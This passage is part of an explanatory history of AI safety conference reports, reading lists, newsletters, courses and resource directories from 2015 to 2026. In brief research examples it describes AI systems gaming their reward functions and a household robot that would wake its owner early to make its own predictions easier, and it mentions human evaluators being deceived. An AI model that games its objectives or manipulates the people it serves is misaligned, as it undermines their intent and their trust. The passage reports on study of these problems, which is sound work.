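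The main conference included a talk on *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper that treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. A designer who writes a reward for a self-driving car may have only clean roads in mind. If the car meets snow and follows the reward literally, it may drive too fast. A car that uses the reward as evidence of the designer's intent can infer that the designer didn't consider snow, and give less weight to the speed the reward recommends. The paper had passed peer review, and the problem it addresses is close to that of side effects in "Concrete Problems".

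David Abel, a reinforcement learning researcher, formed a similar impression at the same meeting. In *NeurIPS 2017*, a post on his website, Abel (2017) wrote that AI safety was "starting to mix with the broader machine learning community" and welcomed the change, though he also called this only an impression. His account is useful corroboration because his five highlights were about other topics, including fusion energy, bias and the reproducibility of published results.

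### New Orleans, 2019

The last of the reports is about a workshop that Krakovna co-organised. Safe ML, at ICLR in May 2019, was meant partly to bring the near-term and long-term communities together, and its organisers arranged the subject so that neither had a section to itself. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, set out three areas:

- Specification, or defining what the system is for, covered reward hacking, side effects, preference learning and fairness.
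- Robustness, or designing the system to withstand disturbances, covered adaptation, verification, worst-case behaviour and safe exploration.
- Assurance, or monitoring and controlling the system, covered interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility.

The scheme shows what some seemingly unrelated problems have in common. A hiring system that is unfair to women and a boat that circles to collect points can both result from an objective that leaves out something its designers cared about.

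The submissions were less balanced than the scheme. Of the 35 accepted papers, five concerned long-term safety and 30 near-term safety. Fourteen of the 30 were about adversarial examples, because half of the near-term submissions were on that topic. Of the other 16, five were on interpretability, three on safe reinforcement learning, three on other kinds of robustness, two each on fairness and verification, and one on privacy.

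One of the five long-term papers, by David Krueger and co-authors, concerned systems that make their own task easier. For example, a household robot that predicts whether its owner will want coffee might be right 60% of the time while the owner sleeps and 95% once the owner is up. It could then improve its score by waking the owner early. Training the robot only to get the next prediction right doesn't reward this, since the benefit comes later. But designers sometimes add an outer round of training, called meta-learning, which compares many learners over longer periods and keeps those that did best. This can favour learners that wake people up, even though nobody intended it. Krueger and co-authors produced the effect in experiments and showed a way to avoid it.

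Ryan Carey's paper tested quantilisation, the remedy that Everitt and Krakovna had analysed two years earlier. Carey altered several standard test environments, including a pinball game, so that the observed reward differed from the true one. In all of them, the quantilising agent earned more true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learner or an agent that imitated demonstrations. The other three papers were on learning to avoid traps with an adviser's help, avoiding catastrophes in unfamiliar environments, and private markets for AI regulation.

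About 100 people came. In the panel discussions, participants agreed that interpretability would help with every safety problem. They also thought work on adversarial examples could help with value alignment, since an agent that games its reward function has in a sense found an adversarial example for it. Someone cautioned that a fix for a present-day system might not be general enough for a much more capable one, even if the two had similar problems.

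### Was long-term safety becoming mainstream?

The reports cover a panel debate in 2015, six papers in 2016, a dedicated workshop in 2017 and 35 papers in 2019. This is not good evidence of steady growth, because Krakovna picked the six papers from a whole conference, while the 35 were everything that one workshop accepted. The reports include six papers on long-term safety for 2016 and five for 2019.

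The two workshops with a known number of papers offer the closest thing to a fair comparison. Krakovna picked out three of the 29 papers (10%) at Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild in 2016 as relevant to long-term safety, and five of the 35 (14%) at Safe ML in 2019. One more paper in 2016 would have closed the gap, and she may well have left out some that qualified, since she was writing up highlights rather than listing every relevant paper.

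The conferences were also growing fast. By NeurIPS's figures, its attendance rose from 3,852 in 2015 to 8,008 in 2017, so the audience for safety talks could have doubled without any increase in the share of attendees interested in safety.

Krakovna organised, moderated or spoke at most of these events. At NIPS 2017, she gave a talk on interpretability for safety and on her corrupted-reward paper (Kumar, 2018, *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*). People who approach a safety speaker afterwards are mostly interested in safety already. This doesn't make her judgement wrong, but it makes Abel's agreement useful support for it.

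Abel added that researchers throughout machine learning had long cared about some of the same problems for different reasons and under different names. If so, part of the change was in what people were willing to call safety. The reports fit a modest version of Krakovna's claim, and she was right to qualify it with "slowly". By 2017 long-term safety had a workshop and a talk in the main programme, whereas two years earlier she had described mainly a debate. But the reports don't show that its share of the field was rising.

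### From the reports to the reading list

At least two papers in the 2016 report are also on the reading list. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" is listed as a paper on value learning, and "Safely Interruptible Agents" is under interruptibility, although it had only a passing mention in the report and wasn't a NIPS paper. The list also includes "Should robots be obedient?", which makes much the same argument as the poster on off-switches and probably developed from it.

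Krakovna probably drew on whatever she was reading at the time for both the reports and the list, rather than building the list from the reports. "Safely Interruptible Agents" had been out since the summer, so she may have added it to the list months before she flew to Barcelona.

Krakovna left the two papers on safe exploration off her list because she excluded areas that already had more researchers. She left out the security research from ICLR 2017 for the same reason. Omitting the exploration papers is a little odd, because she had complained that nearly all the long-term work at NIPS was about inverse reinforcement learning, and those papers were the exceptions.

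### The conferences now

In 2015, one person could still get a fair view of NIPS, which had 403 papers. Reading every abstract at a minute each would take less than seven hours. In 2025, the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, and reading the accepted papers' abstracts at the same speed would take 88 hours. About 26,000 people registered that year. ICLR has grown to a similar size. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions.

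NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with further sites in Atlanta and Paris, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). Its workshop announcement lists 102 workshops, chosen from 454 valid proposals (NeurIPS, 2026). Five of the 48 workshops in Sydney have "alignment", "safety" or some form of "interpret" in their titles. Workshops were once a fairly easy way for a new subject to enter the conference, but the acceptance rate for proposals is now about the same as for papers.

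Alignment researchers also hold their own meetings around the big conferences. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, runs a series of them. Its San Diego meeting, held on the two days before NeurIPS 2025, drew over 300 researchers. That was about three times the turnout at Safe ML in 2019, but equal to only about 1% of NeurIPS 2025 registrations. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that more than 200 people came to the next meeting, and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports nearly 200 at the July meeting held beside ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

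## How newcomers found the posts, and what they use now

FLI republished Krakovna's posts for an audience that followed the institute for its work on large-scale risks and might never have looked up a DeepMind researcher's blog. On its copy of Krakovna's list, FLI now invites readers to join more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers. That figure is from 2026, so it doesn't show how many people saw the posts when they were new.

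Krakovna cross-posted her report on NIPS 2016 to a third outlet, the machine learning blog Approximately Correct, where most readers presumably cared more about the conference than about safety. Zachary Lipton, whose paper on intrinsic fear was one of the six she covered, gave feedback on the post. Someone collecting links to write-ups of the conference added hers to several dozen others, most on general machine learning.

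FLI's republished copy of the reading list doesn't have the blog's notice about the newer version, so anyone who found the list through FLI had to visit the blog to learn that Krakovna had replaced it.

### After the reading

At the end of the list, Krakovna asked readers to tell her about any must-read she had missed. She pointed readers who wanted to do research to a set of guidelines and to the "AI Safety Syllabus". This was almost certainly the syllabus that Jan Leike wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2016, with contributions from Krakovna and others.

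The syllabus is much more demanding than the list, and most of it isn't about safety. In *AI safety syllabus*, Leike (2016) told undergraduates to learn machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning and game theory from textbooks, and to do plenty of exercises. For classical AI alone, he set the first 17 chapters of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook. He advised students to choose a thesis by its supervisor rather than its topic, and then to take a PhD in machine learning or something close to it. They could turn to safety in the last year or two, once they had the technical skills. He also told them to attend the major conferences even without a paper to present, and to read some of the papers beforehand so they had something to talk about. Krakovna's reports would have helped with that, since she named the researchers working on safety and briefly described what each had done.

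A student could finish Krakovna's list in a few weeks and decide whether the subject was interesting. The syllabus would take years and was for someone who had already decided that it was.

In April 2024, 80,000 Hours added a note at the top of the syllabus that the field had progressed substantially. It recommended instead two courses, one of its own pages, and resources collected by AI Safety Support, a group that helps people enter the field. AI Safety Support's long page of links, last updated in December 2024, includes Krakovna's reading list. A reader could have followed links from the list to the syllabus, then to AI Safety Support's page, and back to the list.

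### What the links are worth

Linsefors, who maintains the AI Safety Support page "sporadically", put Krakovna's resources under "Some other reading" and noted that they include key papers for some subfields. She advised newcomers who felt overwhelmed to contact a guidance service, or to look at the highlighted links and ignore the rest. AISafety.com, a directory for people entering the field, also still has the list as one of 24 entries on its *Self-study* page. The site files it under technical alignment rather than introductory material, although the description says it is for getting up to speed on the main ideas.

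An older recommendation came from outside the field, in November 2018, when Robert Schaefer, a research engineer at MIT, told a mailing list on system safety about the website of "an AI researcher who is involved in AI safety". His message, *AI and safety* (Schaefer, 2018), linked to the blog's home page, a post from eight days earlier on the machine learning approach to safety, and Krakovna's database of reward gaming. It didn't mention the reading list or any conference report. The message is good evidence that the blog had reached at least one engineer interested in the safety of other kinds of systems.

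Career advisers now mostly recommend other resources. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) collects 67 resources that its advisers recommend most often, and Krakovna's list isn't among them. A reader could still reach her list in two steps through the first item, AISafety.com.

All of this is weak evidence of influence. A link shows that somebody thought a page was worth recommending, or at least keeping in a directory, but not that anyone read it, let alone changed careers because of it.

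Surveys could in principle give better evidence of what influenced people's careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes two surveys on this question, from 2020 and 2023, with respondents in the low hundreds. The respondents, who included staff at AI labs, were working on global catastrophic risks or fairly likely to do so. The 2020 survey, which its designers expected to take two hours, was long enough to pick up small influences. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* used data from three organisations to look for what stops people from becoming safety researchers. But nobody appears to have measured how Krakovna's list affected careers.

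A survey might miss the list's influence, because someone who found *Superintelligence* through the list would probably remember the book and forget the list. Answers may also be misreported. One person asked a few course participants with machine learning backgrounds what had convinced them, and reported that all three who answered had named *Superintelligence*, but another participant who had been contacted replied that he hadn't mentioned the book at all. Surveys of people already in the field also leave out those who read a list, lost interest and went elsewhere.

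### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, started the Alignment Newsletter as a PhD student at Berkeley. He sent the first issue to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018. The newsletter summarised new work every week for people who didn't have time to read it all, as Krakovna had done after conferences. It covered blog posts as well as papers.

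Shah added his own opinions because he thought that researchers tend to oversell their results and that someone who hadn't done the work could help readers judge its importance. He also kept every item in a searchable spreadsheet. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2019), he suggested thinking of the spreadsheet as the main product and the newsletter as its weekly list of changes.

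After a year the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Usually just over half opened an issue and 10–15% (about 90 to 130 people) clicked a link in it. Shah estimated that even if most researchers in technical safety, strategy and policy had subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the subscribers. To find out who the others were, he looked up 25 random subscribers. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, three were students, and he couldn't easily find five of them at all. The newsletter had reached well beyond the field, although Shah wrote it mainly for technical safety researchers and didn't explain their jargon.

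Shah still couldn't work out whether his newsletter was worth the effort. Each issue took 15 to 20 hours, and he had spent 700 to 800 hours on it over the year, about half of which he would have spent reading and summarising papers anyway. Most weeks nobody commented on the content. He guessed that the newsletter was valuable because people in the field kept thanking him, but he thought there was a real chance he was wrong. Krakovna's list has no published figures of this kind, so any confident estimate of its value is suspect.

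By September 2019 the newsletter had grown from one person's work to a team with eight active summarisers, a separate publisher and an application process, and everyone who helped could be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* reports more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022. The newsletter seems to have stopped soon afterwards, since the latest episode Shah lists in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is for issue 173, from July 2022.

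80,000 Hours now suggests several sources for keeping up with the field, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog and recordings of FAR.AI's alignment workshops. The recordings are the closest of these to a conference report, but someone without much time would still need a person like Krakovna to say which talks to watch.

### Courses

Newcomers came to rely on courses to put the reading in order. The best known was AGI Safety Fundamentals, with a curriculum by Richard Ngo that people could read alone or discuss in a group. *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about*, a forum post last updated in February 2023, describes it as "the most common starting point". Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* was meant for people from a wide range of backgrounds. The archived copy now has a notice at the top saying it is obsolete.

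A course can set the order of readings and the time for each. One alignment curriculum introduces the problem that human evaluators can be deceived, then assigns 15 minutes for DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, which had Krakovna as lead author. The next reading is a five-minute blog post on learning from human preferences. Krakovna's list includes the paper behind that second post, but a beginner reading the list in order would reach it after thirteen other technical papers.

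AISafety.com's self-study page lists four courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Its *AGI Strategy* course is for people new to working on AI safety but "not new to thinking hard", and recent groups have included people from law, medicine and policy. Leike's syllabus was mainly for mathematics and computer science students.

Krakovna has also made a course on DeepMind's approach to safety, which she and Shah announced in February 2025 in *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (Vika and Shah, 2025). (Vika is her name on the forum.) The course consists of short recorded talks and exercises, takes 75 minutes, and covers governance as well as technical work. It's a quicker introduction than the reading list, but it mainly presents one company's view of the problem.

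### AISafety.com

Søren Elverlin, who runs an AI safety reading group, bought the AISafety.com domain in 2017. He announced the site's collection of resources in May 2024, in *AISafety.com* (Elverlin, 2024). He asked readers for the percentage chance that they would use the site within a year and told them to be "brutally honest".

The site has since grown to ten directories, covering self-study courses, communities, events and training programmes, funders, organisations, advisers, media, volunteer projects, jobs, and advice for donors. The media page includes newsletters, podcasts, books and YouTube channels, which visitors can filter by format, according to *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*. A newcomer could use the site to pick a course, join a local group and book a free call with an adviser, none of which Krakovna's list was designed to help with.

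Having so many resources to choose from also caused problems. *New homepage for AI safety resources*, in which the team announced a redesign, says the old site "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". Many regular users knew about only one or two of the ten directories, and often found the others useful once someone showed them. The new home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, gives more direction. Around the start of 2026, it identified one BlueDot course as the standard introduction and one Slack group as the largest place for live discussion.

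The site costs about $100,000 a year to run, according to *About us*. This pays for one full-time and one part-time worker, and more than 30 volunteers also help. Much of their work is checking that entries are current. *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes* explains that lists of courses, funders and local groups generally go out of date. The team had been fixing entries as it heard about changes, Robertson wrote, but then adopted a schedule of twice-weekly checks for new events, fortnightly checks of application deadlines, and a sweep of most of the directories every three months.

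One person can't easily keep that up alongside a job. Vael Gates published *Resources I send to AI researchers about AI safety* (Gates, 2023) in January 2023, and later retired it to have fewer pages to keep updated. Gates sent readers to a resource centre run by Arkose, which advises machine learning professionals interested in safety. The old version remains available as an archive. Retiring a list inconveniences people who bookmarked it, but it's better than leaving newcomers to guess whether the advice is still good.

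### Choosing between them

Krakovna's list is still the best of the three formats for learning what a particular researcher thinks is worth reading. She had read the papers, and her notes gave students some idea of how to approach them. She thanked three people for feedback on the list. A directory has a harder time giving a personal view like this because it has to describe dozens of resources fairly, including competing ones.

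The directory is much better for coverage and for facts that change quickly, such as whether a programme is accepting applications. It's less reliable as a guide to whether the linked material is still good. A check for broken links won't catch a reading list that still loads but has nothing on recent models. AISafety.com's entry for Krakovna's list doesn't include the date she last revised it.

For most beginners a course is probably the best place to start, because it gives them a reading order, a timetable and often other people to argue with. The organisers also have a reason to revise the readings before each new group arrives. But courses can be selective, and participants have to keep to somebody else's schedule. The 2023 forum post also warned that a popular curriculum may get people "thinking in the same ways as everyone else". Krakovna's case for a portfolio of research assumptions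 applies here too, because if thousands of newcomers learn the field from the same eight weeks of readings, they may well make the same guesses about future AI.

Personal lists are a partial remedy, and people still write them. AISafety.com's self-study page includes Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical reading list on a single research agenda, and a guide to agent foundations for people who think alignment needs a strong theory first. Either would be a bad introduction to the whole field, but a student who has finished a general course could use them to learn what it left out.
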